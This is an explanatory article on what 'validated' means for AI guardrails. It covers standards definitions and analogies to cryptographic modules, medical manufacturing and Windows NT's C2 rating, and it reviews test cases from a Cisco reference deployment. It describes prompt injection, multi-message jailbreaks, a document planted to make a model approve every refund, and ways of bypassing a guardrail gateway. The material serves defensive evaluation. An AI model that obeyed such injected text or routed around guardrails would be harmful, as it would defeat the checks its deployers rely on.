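# What Validation Means for AI Guardrails and Reference Deployments

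## Guardrails, guardrail frameworks and reference deployments

An AI guardrail is a check outside an AI model that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or attempted actions, and allows, blocks, alters or logs them. The models here are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but the training is imperfect and does not cover a company's own rules about refunds or customer records. A guardrail gives the company a control it can change without retraining the model.

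Companies use the word "validated" for both the guardrails they sell and the whole system designs they publish that include guardrails. The word has several meanings, and what a test covered depends on which part of the system the testers examined, so this section describes the parts first.

### The path of one request

A customer using the support assistant on a shop's website might type her name and email address, say that order 123 never arrived, and ask to cancel it and get a refund.

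A check screens her message before the model reads it. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the manual for its NeMo Guardrails software, lists what such an input check usually looks for: unsafe content, off-topic requests, personal data, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Instead of blocking the message, the check can replace her name and address with labels and pass the rest along. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that a developer can make the model wait for the check or run the two at the same time. Running them together is faster, but the model may already be working on a message that the check then rejects.

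Next, the assistant searches the shop's documents for the refund policy and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A retrieval guardrail can filter those passages, because a document may contain another customer's details or text that somebody planted to steer the model.

The model now has the message and the policy. To cancel the order, it has to call a tool, which is ordinary software that does something in the world. A model set up to work through tools is called an agent. A guardrail can inspect the proposed call, for example to check that order 123 is hers, and then inspect what the tool returns. OpenAI's example for this step is also a function that cancels orders, and it requires human approval. The run pauses until someone approves or rejects the cancellation, then resumes.

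Finally, the model writes its reply, and an output check runs before the customer sees it. The check may compare the reply with the retrieved policy, remove sensitive data, or replace the reply with a stock refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison the benchmarking firm ran in partnership with NVIDIA, notes that the system may have to hold text back until the output check finishes.

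Few installations have all of these. NVIDIA calls input and output checks the most common, and gaps elsewhere are easy to overlook. In OpenAI's software, when several agents work in a chain, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer. A shop that wants to check every cancellation has to attach the check to the cancellation tool. In Microsoft's Foundry service, an agent's guardrail completely overrides the guardrail on the underlying model. If the agent's guardrail has no control for tool calls, nothing scans them, however strict the model's own settings are. A company can therefore truthfully say that its assistant has guardrails even if none of them cover the step that moves money.

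### Rules, classifiers and judges

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, sorts guardrails into three types by mechanism: rule-based, model-based and LLM-based (using a large language model).

The simplest guardrail is a fixed rule. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* gives a starter configuration with a pattern that blocks any message containing words such as "password" or "secret", or digits formatted like a US Social Security number. Such rules are fast and predictable but blunt. The pattern blocks Red Hat's test message, "Here is my password for the system", but it would also block "I forgot my password", which is probably one of the most common messages sent to support desks. The configuration's personal-data detector blocks "My name is John Smith". Red Hat offers the configuration as a quick demonstration, not as a policy for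 a real business, but anyone who adopts it has to recognize that.

Many other guardrails are classifiers, models that give each text a score and leave a threshold to settle what happens. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the familiar case of a spam filter: the model puts the chance that an email is spam at 0.75, say, and the email goes into the spam folder only if 0.75 is above the line that someone has drawn. Guard models built on language models can work in the same way. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe one that answers "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. Behind that word are two raw scores, one for each possible answer, which the software turns into a probability:

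$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

If the raw score for "unsafe" is 1 higher than the raw score for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is about 0.73. The guardrail blocks the message if the threshold is 0.5 or 0.7, but with the same model and a threshold of 0.8, it lets the same message through.

The last kind uses a language model as a judge. Red Hat's sample judge receives ten company rules and the user's message, then answers yes or no to whether the message should be blocked. The judge can be a separate model or the same model it is guarding. A judge handles nuance better than a word pattern does, but every check requires another model call, and the result depends on how well the judge follows its instructions. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* tells developers to treat its example instructions only as a starting point and to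 do their own evaluation before production use. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* reports median delays of about 1.5 seconds for a judge running on the small model GPT-4.1 mini and more than 7 seconds for one running on GPT-5.

These kinds overlap. For example, OpenAI's jailbreak judge returns a confidence score and acts only when the score is above a threshold, as a classifier does.

### From a guard model to a working installation

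Four different things go by the name of "guardrails" in product literature, or come wrapped up with them.

A guard model is a single classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma. According to Artificial Analysis, its only task is to decide whether a piece of content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. It has no effect unless other software sends it text and acts on the result.

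A guardrail framework is software that runs the checks a developer chooses. The standard example is NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, in which the developer writes a configuration file that names the checks, when they run and what happens when one is triggered. NVIDIA's catalogue of ready-made checks includes its own guard models, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, judge instructions, pattern rules and paid services from other firms. Two companies can therefore both use NeMo Guardrails and have no check in common. A detection figure for the framework alone would mean very little, because detection depends on the configuration. NVIDIA advertises a gain in policy compliance for about half a second of delay, but that result applies to a particular set of five guardrails running in parallel.

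A reference architecture is a published plan that sets out which components to use and how they connect. For the shop, it might specify a certain server and language model, a document store, a framework with two guard models, and a gateway in front of the tools. Because it is a document, nobody can test what it blocks by sending it messages.

A reference deployment is a working installation built to such a plan, usually in a vendor's laboratory. Testers can attack it because it has versions, settings, thresholds and test data. The shop's own installation is a separate system that may follow the same plan but uses the shop's own documents and its own tool for cancelling orders.

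### Who is involved

The guardrail vendor makes the guard model or the framework. An integrator assembles components into a product or system. The deployer runs the result for its own staff or customers, and the end user is the person typing. In the example, the shop is the deployer and the customer with the missing order is the end user.

One firm can hold more than one of these roles, and a single component can pass through several firms. Red Hat, a software company, ships NVIDIA's framework inside its OpenShift AI platform, and its customers need no subscription with NVIDIA. That makes Red Hat an integrator of NVIDIA's work and a vendor to the shop. Red Hat also decides which parts to recommend for production. It labels one feature, which applies the guardrails to agents' tool calls at a shared gateway, a "Technology Preview" and does not recommend it for production. If the shop used that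 feature in production to check its cancellations, it would be going against its supplier's advice.

The personal-data detector that blocked John Smith is an open-source component named Presidio. Red Hat's configuration, NVIDIA's catalogue and OpenAI's guardrail library all include it. OpenAI's *Guardrails* states that OpenAI has neither developed nor verified such third-party components, and that developers are responsible for appropriate safeguards around sensitive content. The shop may well have assumed that one of its suppliers had checked the detector.

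### Counting the errors

A guardrail can go wrong by letting through something it should have stopped, or by stopping something legitimate. Suppose the shop's staff take 1,000 old messages and agree that the guardrail should stop 100 and pass the other 900. They then run it on these messages at three thresholds. The numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful, stopped | Harmful, missed | Legitimate, blocked | Legitimate, allowed |
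|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 8 | 135 | 765 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 891 |

In the row for 0.5, the guardrail stops 80 of 100 harmful messages, so its detection rate, or recall, is 80% and its miss rate is 20%. It wrongly stops 45 of 900 legitimate messages, so its false-block rate, or false positive rate, is 5%.

Precision has a different denominator. It is the share of the guardrail's blocks that were justified, here 80 of 125, or 64%. So a guardrail that wrongly stops only one legitimate message in twenty can still be wrong in more than a third of its blocks. (Precision would be lower still if harmful messages were rarer than the one in ten assumed here.)

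The F1 score folds precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and it is low whenever either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71$$

With the threshold lowered to 0.3, the guardrail catches 92% of harmful messages, but it also blocks 15% of legitimate ones, and its F1 score falls to 0.56. With the threshold raised to 0.7, it blocks only 1% of legitimate messages but misses 40% of harmful ones. The F1 score at 0.7 is 0.71, the same as at 0.5. A buyer who saw only that score could not tell that the guardrail misses twice as many harmful messages at 0.7 as at 0.5 and blocks one-fifth as many legitimate ones.

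The better choice depends on how much harm each type of error does. Artificial Analysis suggests that consumer chat and creative tools can tolerate a few misses to avoid blocking legitimate content, while clinical tools and child-safety systems should accept more false blocks. However, *TWGuard* (2026), a case study in adapting guard models to a local language setting, reports from field use that false blocks can substantially degrade the user's experience and raise maintenance costs.

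The trade-off in real products can be steeper than in the invented table. One of the older jailbreak checks in NVIDIA's catalogue divides a message's length by its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds the text, and blocks anything above 89.79. On NVIDIA's data, that catches 31.19% of jailbreaks and wrongly blocks 7.44% of harmless prompts. Based on the spread of scores NVIDIA publishes, catching three quarters of the jailbreaks would mean lowering the threshold to about 12.9, which would block more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. Modern guard models do far better, but they still make errors of both kinds. *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 of them, singles out PolyGuard-8B for its balance on user prompts, and that model missed 9.58% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 9.11% of the safe ones.

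Some guardrails also can't be adjusted in small steps. OpenAI tested its jailbreak judge on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, precision was 97% at a detection rate of 90%. At a detection rate of 95%, precision fell to 50%, the same as if the judge had blocked every conversation. At a false-block rate of 1%, it caught none of the attacks. The judge probably produces only a few distinct scores, so there is no useful threshold between them.

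Other guard models have an adjustable strictness setting. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, labels some content "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe. Wang and Li, who have a competing product, report F1 scores for the largest version of Qwen3Guard on two public sets of English prompts. On ToxicChat, strict mode scored 68.9 out of 100 and loose mode scored 82.8. On Aegis, strict mode scored higher, with 91.4 against 76.0 for loose mode. The people who labelled the two sets evidently used different standards for what counts as harmful, so neither mode works best on both.

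Thresholds do not carry over from one product to another either. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with Guardrails*, the manual for a second framework, suggests 0.5 as a safe starting point but adds that the right value varies by detector. OpenAI suggests starting its jailbreak judge at 0.7. Microsoft uses words instead of numbers. Its "Low" setting blocks the most, because it flags content of low severity and everything worse, while "High" flags only the most severe content. Yet Microsoft's table describes "Low" as the least restrictive setting and "High" as the most restrictive, so an administrator who relied on the table to tighten the filter would loosen it.

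## What "validation" means and how it differs from verification and certification

In the main sense used in engineering standards, validating something means confirming with evidence that it meets the requirements of a particular use. A company that calls its guardrail validated should therefore be able to say what it needed the guardrail to do and in which assistant. But the word also has looser official meanings, so a company can truthfully call a guardrail validated without specifying either.

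### The standard definitions

The definitions that other bodies quote most come from ISO 9000, the vocabulary for quality management of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). NIST's *verification* and NIST's *validation*, two entries in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give the wording of 2015. Both words mean "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence". In verification, the evidence confirms that "specified requirements have been fulfilled". In validation, it confirms that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". (In May, ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced the 2015 edition and modified some of its definitions.)

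Suppose the shop's specification requires the guardrail to block any message containing a payment card number. Staff verify the guardrail by sending it card numbers and checking whether it blocks them. To validate it, they also have to ask whether blocking card numbers is what the support desk needs.

The engineering association IEEE distinguishes verification from validation in nearly the same way. The current edition of its standard 1012 (IEEE, 2025) covers both whether the products of each development activity "conform to the requirements of that activity" and whether the finished product "satisfies its intended use and user needs". The 2004 edition, which the US Department of Energy's *Validation* quotes, also says that validated software "solves the right problem". But its definition also allows validation to mean only checking whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which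 ISO calls verification. A vendor that has checked its guardrail only against its own specification can therefore cite an IEEE definition for calling the guardrail validated.

NIST's glossary also defines validation in different ways. Under one definition, a thing is validated if it is "acceptable according to a pre-defined set of tests", with no mention of a use. Another, which NIST applies to satellite ground systems, requires evidence that the system achieves its intended use "in its intended operational environment with the desired level of trustworthiness". A guardrail could meet the first definition by passing ten tests that its own vendor wrote, but meeting the second would take much more work.

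### A thing, a requirement and a use

Measurement scientists have a compact way of putting the stricter idea. IUPAC's *validation*, an entry from the international union of chemists, records their definition: "verification, where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". If T is the thing, R the requirement and U the use, then

$$\text{Validated}(T, R, U) \iff \text{Meets}(T, R) \ \text{and} \ \text{Adequate}(R, U)$$

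with objective evidence for both parts on the right.

In the shop's case, T might be a guard model at a certain version with the threshold at 0.5, plus the software that acts on its scores. R might be that it stops at least 75% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks at most 5% of legitimate ones. U is a support chat that can cancel orders. In the invented test on 1,000 old messages, the guardrail stopped 80% of harmful messages and wrongly blocked 5% of legitimate ones, so it met R. Meeting R doesn't show that R is adequate for U. Missing up to a quarter of harmful messages may be tolerable if another check stands between a missed message and a refund, and reckless if none does. Somebody has to study the use to judge whether R is adequate, because the test doesn't measure that.

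A claim that a system is "validated" is incomplete unless it states the requirement and the intended use. A buyer needs the requirement to know what result would have counted as a failure, and the use to judge whether the requirement was demanding enough. A phrase such as "validated for enterprise use" hardly helps, because it covers uses as different as a hospital's and a hotel chain's.

IUPAC notes that the conditions of use in a validation "can be real or simulated". Electropedia's *validation* (2024), from the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, also allows both while stressing the system's operational environment. So a vendor can validate a guardrail in a laboratory, but only for the uses that the simulation resembles.

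### When the guardrail does the validating

In guardrail software, "validate" often means to check a single piece of text. Guardrails AI, a company that publishes an open-source guardrail framework, calls its individual checks validators. One validator might look for a phone number in a reply, and another might check that the reply has a required format. The developer chooses what happens when a check fails, such as raising an error or having the model try again. The usage comes from ordinary programming, where a web form validates an email address by checking that it contains an @ sign.

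In this sense, "every response is validated" means that a check ran on every response, whether or not its result was right. At the threshold of 0.5, the shop's guardrail let through 20 of the 100 harmful messages, and all 20 had passed validation. The claim would still be true if the validator let everything through. Validating the validator requires comparing its decisions with the right answers on the kind of text it will be used on.

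(Machine-learning developers have yet another use of the word. Their "validation set" is data that they hold back from training and use to choose settings such as the threshold. A guard model will tend to look good on that set, because its developers picked the settings that did best there.)

### Testing, benchmarking, certification and accreditation

Several neighbouring words turn up in the same product literature. The table gives a sentence that somebody could truthfully say in each case.

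| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Testing | "We sent the guardrail 1,000 old messages, and it stopped 80 of the 100 harmful ones." |
| Benchmarking | "On the same public set of prompts, it scores higher than four rival products." |
| Verification | "The specification asks for a detection rate of 75%, and it reached 80%." |
| Validation | "We worked out what our support chat needs, and the guardrail meets it." |
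| Certification | "An outside body states that the guardrail meets a published standard." |
| Accreditation | "A national authority confirms that the laboratory is competent to run these tests." |

Validation is a conclusion drawn from evidence, and testing is one way to produce that evidence. IUPAC notes that it can also come from calculations or a review of documents. For a guardrail, reading the configuration may be the quickest way to find that no check covers the cancellation tool.

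A benchmark is a single test run on several products so that buyers can compare them. It usually has no pass mark and isn't designed for a particular deployment. For instance, Wang and Li report F1 scores for Qwen3Guard's two modes, but the shop can't tell from those scores whether either mode is good enough for its customers.

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, a person or a company's procedures meet stated requirements, which can be demanding or trivial. Accreditation is an authority's confirmation that a certifier or a laboratory is competent to do its job. Under ISO/IEC 17000, the ISO standard that defines these terms, nobody can accredit a guardrail, only the organisation that assesses it. The standard's second edition added definitions of impartiality and independence, and the tester's independence matters a good deal for guardrails too.

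US government security offices long used both words differently. Howard, in *Glossary*, describes the package of documents behind an accreditation decision: a security plan for the system, the results of its security certification, and a list of actions still to take. An official read the package and decided whether the system could go into operation. Certification was thus the technical assessment of an installed system, and accreditation was a manager's acceptance of the remaining risk. (US agencies now mostly call that decision an authorization.)

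### Hard cases

Suppose the shop's specification covers abusive language and card numbers, and the guardrail blocks every example of both. It passes verification. But the specification omits the main danger, which is a customer who persuades the assistant to refund somebody else's order. Under the measurement scientists' definition, the guardrail is not validated, because the requirements are inadequate for the intended use.

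ISO's wording leaves a little more room for argument. SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, from an online reference work for systems engineers, interprets ISO's definition to mean that the system satisfies customer and user needs "as stated and agreed". If nobody stated the need to protect other people's orders, a vendor could argue that the guardrail had met every agreed need. The stricter definition is more useful here because attackers look for what the specification left out. More testing against the same specification would make everyone more confident without revealing the gap.

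The reverse case is a guardrail that works well but has never been tested. It may stop 95% of attacks, but it is unvalidated because validation requires objective evidence. A year with few reported problems adds only limited evidence, since staff see blocked messages and complaints, but most missed attacks leave no mark unless somebody looks for them. A validated guardrail, in turn, may not work, because the evidence may have come from a sample that was unrepresentative by chance, or the product may have changed since.

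A shop with no written specification might try a guardrail on real messages and find that it does the job. This looks like an example of validation without verification, which ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, considers possible. SEBoK describes validation as building on verification, while measurement scientists define it as a kind of verification. The disagreement is partly about whether requirements are written down. Staff who decide that the guardrail works are applying some requirement, even an unwritten one. But unless they write it down, they can't show a colleague what the guardrail passed or repeat the judgement after an update.

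A vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the case most likely to mislead a buyer. The 2023 standard covers how an organisation manages AI and requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a process for improvement. The certifying auditor examines the vendor's management system, so T in the formula is that system, not the guardrail. The certificate contains no detection rate, and a certified vendor can sell a guardrail that misses 40% of harmful messages. It still has some value, because a company with working procedures is more likely to keep test records and to notice when a product gets worse. A buyer could reasonably ask a certified vendor for those records, since the certificate can't replace them.

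### Cryptographic modules

Among other fields that define "validated," encryption probably has the strictest definition. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages the keys. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information must use modules validated under a federal standard, currently FIPS 140-3.

The vendor takes the module to an accredited laboratory, which tests it against the published requirements. A joint programme of NIST and the Canadian government then reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate. The certificate lists the module's version, its security level from 1 to 4, and the operating systems and hardware the laboratory ran it on. An accompanying document, the security policy, explains how to set up the module.

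Many of these modules can also run older or non-standard algorithms, which some customers need for compatibility. The standard therefore defines an approved mode of operation, in which the module's security services use approved algorithms. Under many certificates, the validation holds only when the module operates in this mode. An agency that buys a validated module and switches on an unapproved algorithm can therefore be outside the validation, even though the module's code is unchanged. The programme also makes no statement about whether a module works correctly on an operating system that its certificate does not list.

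In ISO's terms this is mostly verification followed by certification, because the laboratory checks the module against a general standard rather than one agency's needs. The US government has used "validated" in this way for decades. NIST's quarterly *Validated Products List* included products tested for conformance to standards for programming languages such as COBOL and Fortran. A validated module does not protect data that an application fails to send through it.

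Guardrail vendors mostly have no equivalent of the public standard, the accredited laboratory or the certificate that ties the result to a version and a mode. Part of the reason is technical. A standard encryption algorithm has one correct output for a given key, message and settings, so a laboratory can check a module's output exactly. But people disagree about what a guardrail's output should be, as the labellers of Qwen3Guard's two test sets evidently did. A standard for guardrails would have to settle such disagreements, or at least specify whose labels to use.

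### Medical manufacturing

Makers of drugs and medical devices validate a process when they can't fully check its results afterwards. One example is a machine that heat-seals sterile instruments into pouches. Tearing a pouch open is a good test of the seal but ruins the pouch, so the manufacturer needs evidence that the process itself is reliable. A 1987 guideline from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), quoted in the *Glossary* of the pharmaceutical engineers' society ISPE, calls for documented evidence that "a specific process will consistently produce a product meeting its predetermined specifications".

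Manufacturers commonly gather that evidence in three stages of qualification, which NIST defines generally as showing whether something can meet specified requirements. In installation qualification, staff confirm that the right machine is in place, connected and calibrated to specification. In operational qualification, they run it at the limits of the permitted temperatures and sealing times to establish the range of settings within which the seals hold. In performance qualification, they run it under normal production conditions, with the usual operators and materials, and check that the seals are consistently good.

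The company that sells the sealing machine can write test scripts for the early stages, but it can't complete the last stage for a factory whose operators and pouches it has never seen. Guardrail validation mostly lacks this built-in division between what the supplier can show and what only the user can. A vendor's laboratory tests of a guard model can show how detection and false blocks change with the threshold, which corresponds at most to operational qualification. In the shop, installation qualification would mean confirming that a check is attached to the cancellation tool, and performance qualification would require the shop's own messages.

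The word "consistently" also matters for guardrails, because a language model acting as a judge may give different answers to the same message on different runs. One correct block is therefore weak evidence that the guardrail will block the same message again.

In this practice, the manufacturer validates the process and keeps the records, which FDA inspectors can examine. Unlike in the encryption programme, an outside body does not have to certify the process. When the manufacturer changes the process, it has to consider whether to validate it again. A deployer that uses a guard model over the internet may not know that the vendor has changed it.

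### Windows NT without a network

A well-documented case from the 1990s shows how people can apply a sound evaluation beyond the conditions it covered. The US Department of Defense had published criteria for secure computers in a document known as the Orange Book. Its National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), evaluated commercial products against these criteria under the programme described in the center's *Trusted Product Evaluations*. To reach level C2, a system had to identify each user, let file owners control access to their files, and record security events, among other things.

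Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 reached C2 in the summer of 1995. *C2 Security Overview* cites the final evaluation report, dated 23 June, whose title specifies Windows NT Workstation and Server, version 3.5, with US Service Pack 3. On the same page, which is headed "Network Operating System", Microsoft states that the evaluation of NT as a standalone system was complete and that the evaluation of its networking functions was still in process.

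Novell, whose competing product NetWare was undergoing its own network evaluation, was blunter. It argued that installing a network board took an NT machine outside the rating because the evaluators had not tested that configuration. In a later article, Novell added that the evaluators had tested NT with no network adapters installed. Novell had an obvious interest in saying so, but Microsoft's own account confirms that the completed evaluation did not include networking. *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT*, a Microsoft support article, explains that the company left some components out to save time and reduce the NSA's workload, not because they would fail.

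Besides leaving out the network, the evaluators used two Compaq computers with their floppy drives disabled, according to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995). This mattered because a consultant, Robert Wainright, had shown a conference audience that spring how to start an NT computer from a floppy disk and then read, copy and delete protected files without leaving a trace. NT's access controls didn't stop him because they were never running. The NSA told reporters that a system could get a C2 rating only if its software and hardware together prevented unauthorised starts from a floppy disk, a requirement the two Compaqs met.

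Meanwhile, the Defense Information Systems Agency was planning to install NT on every system connected to a network of 6,500 nodes. A contractor had already told the agency that the floppy weakness left NT unable to provide the required C2 features. The agency's chief information officer, Sarah Jane League, said she was unaware of those conclusions and had approved the installations. "We look to NSA for authority on these matters," she said, and the NSA had just certified NT. The agency was therefore treating a rating for standalone machines without floppy drives as a reason to trust thousands of machines on a network. Microsoft said administrators had to restrict access to the drives. Security experts replied that users rarely took such precautions, though several of the people Route Fifty interviewed worked for companies that sold floppy drive locks.

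By using the word "certified", League obscured a distinction that Microsoft itself drew between evaluating a product in a stated configuration and certifying a particular installation. Microsoft's *Deploying Windows NT 4.0 in a C2 Evaluated Configuration* later repeated the warning that setting up a computer in an evaluated configuration does not make it a certified system.

Still, the evaluation applied to a named configuration, which guardrail validation mostly lacks, so anyone who checked the conditions could see that networking was missing. The next evaluation included networking, but under even narrower conditions. Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2* specifies Service Pack 6a, one additional security patch and four models of Compaq server. Such precision takes time, and Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) records that the US government announced the result on 2 December 1999,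 more than three years after NT 4.0 went on sale. Its successor, Windows 2000, came out eleven weeks later.

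## What has been tested in a validated reference design

Guardrail designs have no counterpart to the NSA's evaluation reports, so buyers have to rely on vendors' own accounts of what they tested. Cisco's case study of its Secure AI Factory, last updated on 31 August 2026, is unusually detailed. Secure AI Factory is a product line for companies that want to run AI models on their own premises, and the case study covers one reference deployment in Atlanta. Cisco describes the deployment as validated in the laboratory but warns that it is not a fully hardened production system.

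### The Atlanta build

The installation has ten servers, grouped into two clusters that each work as one system. One cluster runs the assistant's language models, from Meta and NVIDIA, along with a document store and the software that searches it. The other runs the guardrail product, Cisco AI Defense, which uses several classifiers and a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B. Cisco separated the two so that the guardrail's models would not compete with the assistant's for graphics processors. The split also creates a point between the clusters where the guardrail can inspect traffic.

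Applications in this design should never contact a language model directly. They send each request to a shared gateway, where AI Defense checks the user's prompt against an administrator's policy. For each category of problem, the policy determines whether AI Defense logs it, refuses the request or rewrites the text. If the prompt passes, the system searches the document store, adds the passages it finds and sends everything to the model. The reply also goes through AI Defense on its way back. A network rule should stop applications from reaching a model by any other route. Cisco treats the combination of this rule and inspection as the core of its security argument, because a guardrail can't protect against requests that bypass it.

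AI Defense can also check text without intercepting traffic. Any program can send text to its Inspection API, which returns a verdict and leaves the program to act on it. Cisco tested both the API and the gateway.

### Six test cases

Several of the tests use prompt injection, which means text that tries to override the instructions a developer has given the model.

| Test | What the testers sent | What counted as a pass | Result |
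|---|---|---|---|
| TC-01 | Single-message attacks from an automated tool | The run finishes and produces a risk report | Pass |
| TC-02 | Attacks that unfold over several messages | Not applicable | Not run |
| TC-03 | A harmless prompt and a prompt injection, to the API | Allow the first, block the second | Two passes |
| TC-04 | Clean text, text shaped like a Social Security number and text shaped like a credential, to the API | Allow the first, flag the other two | Two passes, one failure |
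| TC-05 | A prompt injection and text shaped like a Social Security number, through the gateway | Handle both correctly | Two passes |
| TC-06 | An unsafe reply from the model, through the gateway | Block it before it reaches the user | Two passes |

TC-01 provides the least information about the guardrail. AI Defense includes a red-teaming tool, which attacks a model before launch and grades its responses. According to Cisco, the pass proves that the tool runs from start to finish and produces a report organised by two public catalogues of attacks on AI systems. The published result does not include the report's findings. The test would have passed even if the model had given in to every attack, because the tool would still have produced a report.

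The other four completed tests do concern the guardrail's decisions. Together they have nine recorded results, apparently one for each piece of text, of which eight are passes. (For TC-06, Cisco records two passes but describes only the blocked reply.)

Those eight passes probably rule out two faults that a new installation can easily have: a policy that nobody attached to the application, and replies that skip inspection on the way back. Robert Wainright's floppy disk got past Windows NT because NT's access controls were not running, and a test with a single known attack is a quick way to find out whether a control is running. But the testers appear to have sent just two prompt injections and two harmless texts, far too few to estimate a detection rate or a false-block rate.

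The laboratory's logs don't add much. Cisco's headline results include 130,000 to 160,000 security events a day sent from the assistant's cluster to its monitoring software. These are mostly records of programs starting, files opening and machines connecting, so the number shows that logging works. The one alert rule for AI Defense fired seven times in 90 days. Cisco attributes this partly to a default setting under which AI Defense logs only the messages it blocks. With that setting, an attack that the guardrail missed would not appear in its log.

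### The credential that got through

In the third part of TC-04, the guardrail let through a test message containing a password and a string beginning "sk-proj-", in the form of a secret key for OpenAI's services. Anyone who obtains such a key can use those services at the key owner's expense.

Cisco found the reason by elimination. The policy was active and covered both directions, because it had blocked a Social Security number sent to the same application and one in a reply. That left the detectors. The administrator had switched on those for prompt injection, unsafe content and a fixed list of personal data types, which does not include access keys.

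This is a small example of the "specification" problem, and Cisco's product description makes it worse. Cisco's table of guardrail categories lists credentials among the things the sensitive-information guardrail catches. A buyer who read only that table would have expected the product to block the message by default, and only the test showed that it didn't.

To fix the failure in TC-04, Cisco recommends turning on a detector for secrets or adding a custom pattern for keys that begin with "sk-" or "sk-proj-", then rerunning the test. The custom pattern would make the test pass, but it would miss another company's keys if they had a different format, and it would miss the password if somebody sent that alone. Cisco also recommends recording a product shortcoming if AI Defense has no detector for secrets, so the team had evidently not established whether it has one when it published.

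People sometimes paste keys into text. For example, the original test plan had an AI Defense key written into its instructions, and Cisco says the laboratory has to replace the key.

### The test that could not run

TC-02 would have tested the model with attacks spread over several messages, each adapted to the model's last reply. Each message may look harmless by itself. For example, a customer who wants somebody else's order refunded might first chat about delivery times, then claim to be a member of staff, and ask for the refund only at the end.

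Cisco's red-teaming tool can't run conversational jailbreaks on the arrangement used in Atlanta, in which AI Defense inspects text on the company's own servers and administrators manage it through Cisco's cloud. Cisco chose that arrangement to keep prompts on the premises. It acknowledges that these attacks are common in the real world and that its laboratory tests don't cover them. Because the limit is in Cisco's own tool, the testers could presumably have used a different one or typed a few conversations by hand.

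### What else Cisco left unvalidated

Several of the gaps lie outside the guardrail but affect what it can achieve.

Cisco describes five nested barriers that a compromised program would have to cross to send data to the internet. The outer two do not yet work. The edge firewall is in the rack, but nobody has configured it, and a temporary bypass is in place.

**The default-deny network rules** block every connection that an administrator hasn't allowed, and should force every application through the gateway. Cisco has defined two tests for these rules but has run neither. In one, a new program tries to reach a model before anyone has permitted it to. In the other, an intruder tries to move from one program to another. Yet Cisco writes that a misconfigured or compromised application cannot bypass inspection, which the first test would check. TC-05 and TC-06 show what happens to traffic that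 goes through the gateway, so they can't rule out a route around it.

**Failures and heavy loads.** Nobody switched off a server, pulled out a cable or flooded the system with requests. A failure test would show whether the gateway lets requests through or refuses them when AI Defense stops answering. Letting them through removes the guardrail without warning, while refusing them takes the assistant down. Either may be right for a particular company, but the company needs to know which one its gateway does.

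**Retrieved documents.** AI Defense checks the user's prompt before the system adds passages from the document store, so a poisoned document reaches the model uninspected. If somebody planted an instruction in the shop's refund policy to approve every refund, the input check would cover only the customer's innocent question. Cisco describes the check on the reply as a second line of defence, but a polite confirmation of a refund contains nothing that looks unsafe. Answering questions from a company's documents is a main purpose of the Atlanta build, so this gap affects ordinary use. Cisco plans to add inspection after retrieval.

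Cisco states that prompts and responses never leave the company and grades this arrangement "Validated", but it notes that it has not independently captured the outgoing traffic to prove this. The grade is therefore based on how the product is meant to work and on the fact that inspection succeeded on the local servers.

### How Cisco grades its evidence

Most of these gaps are easy to find because Cisco grades each control. "Validated" means the control is deployed and a test has verified it, with evidence. "Deployed" means the control is in place but not yet verified. "Partial" and "Known issue" both mean the control is deployed but has a documented gap, and "Roadmap" means Cisco has designed the control but not built it.

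Of the 28 rows in the summary, 15 have the grade "Validated". Only three of those, TC-03, TC-05 and TC-06, depend on the guardrail's decision about a piece of text. Most of the others check things like whether the switches are in sync, the storage works and the servers match the inventory. A single check can settle these questions, at least for that day. Prompt injection is different because attackers can word an injection in endless ways, and a guardrail that blocks one wording may miss the next. The "Validated" grade does not distinguish between these two kinds of test.

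The problem is clearest in the table of threats at the end of the case study, where Cisco marks prompt injection "Validated" and cites TC-03 and TC-05, each of which seems to have sent one injection. The summary of controls lists blocking of single-message injections as "Validated", testing of multi-message attacks as "Partial" and inspection of retrieved documents as "Roadmap". The table of threats combines all three into one row marked "Validated", so someone who read only that table would believe that the design had dealt with prompt injection.

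In a note to the same table, Cisco argues that the design has defence in depth even where tests are pending, because no row depends on a single control. This argument is based on the design rather than on test results. Two untested controls may both fail, and an attacker who bypasses the gateway also bypasses the inspection that takes place there.

Cisco says a reference architecture asserts that the components fit together, whereas a validated design "proves it and records where the proof stops". Proving that the components fit together doesn't show whether the guardrail is good enough for a hospital or a shop, since Cisco describes the use only broadly, as enterprise AI workloads, including assistants that retrieve passages from a company's documents.

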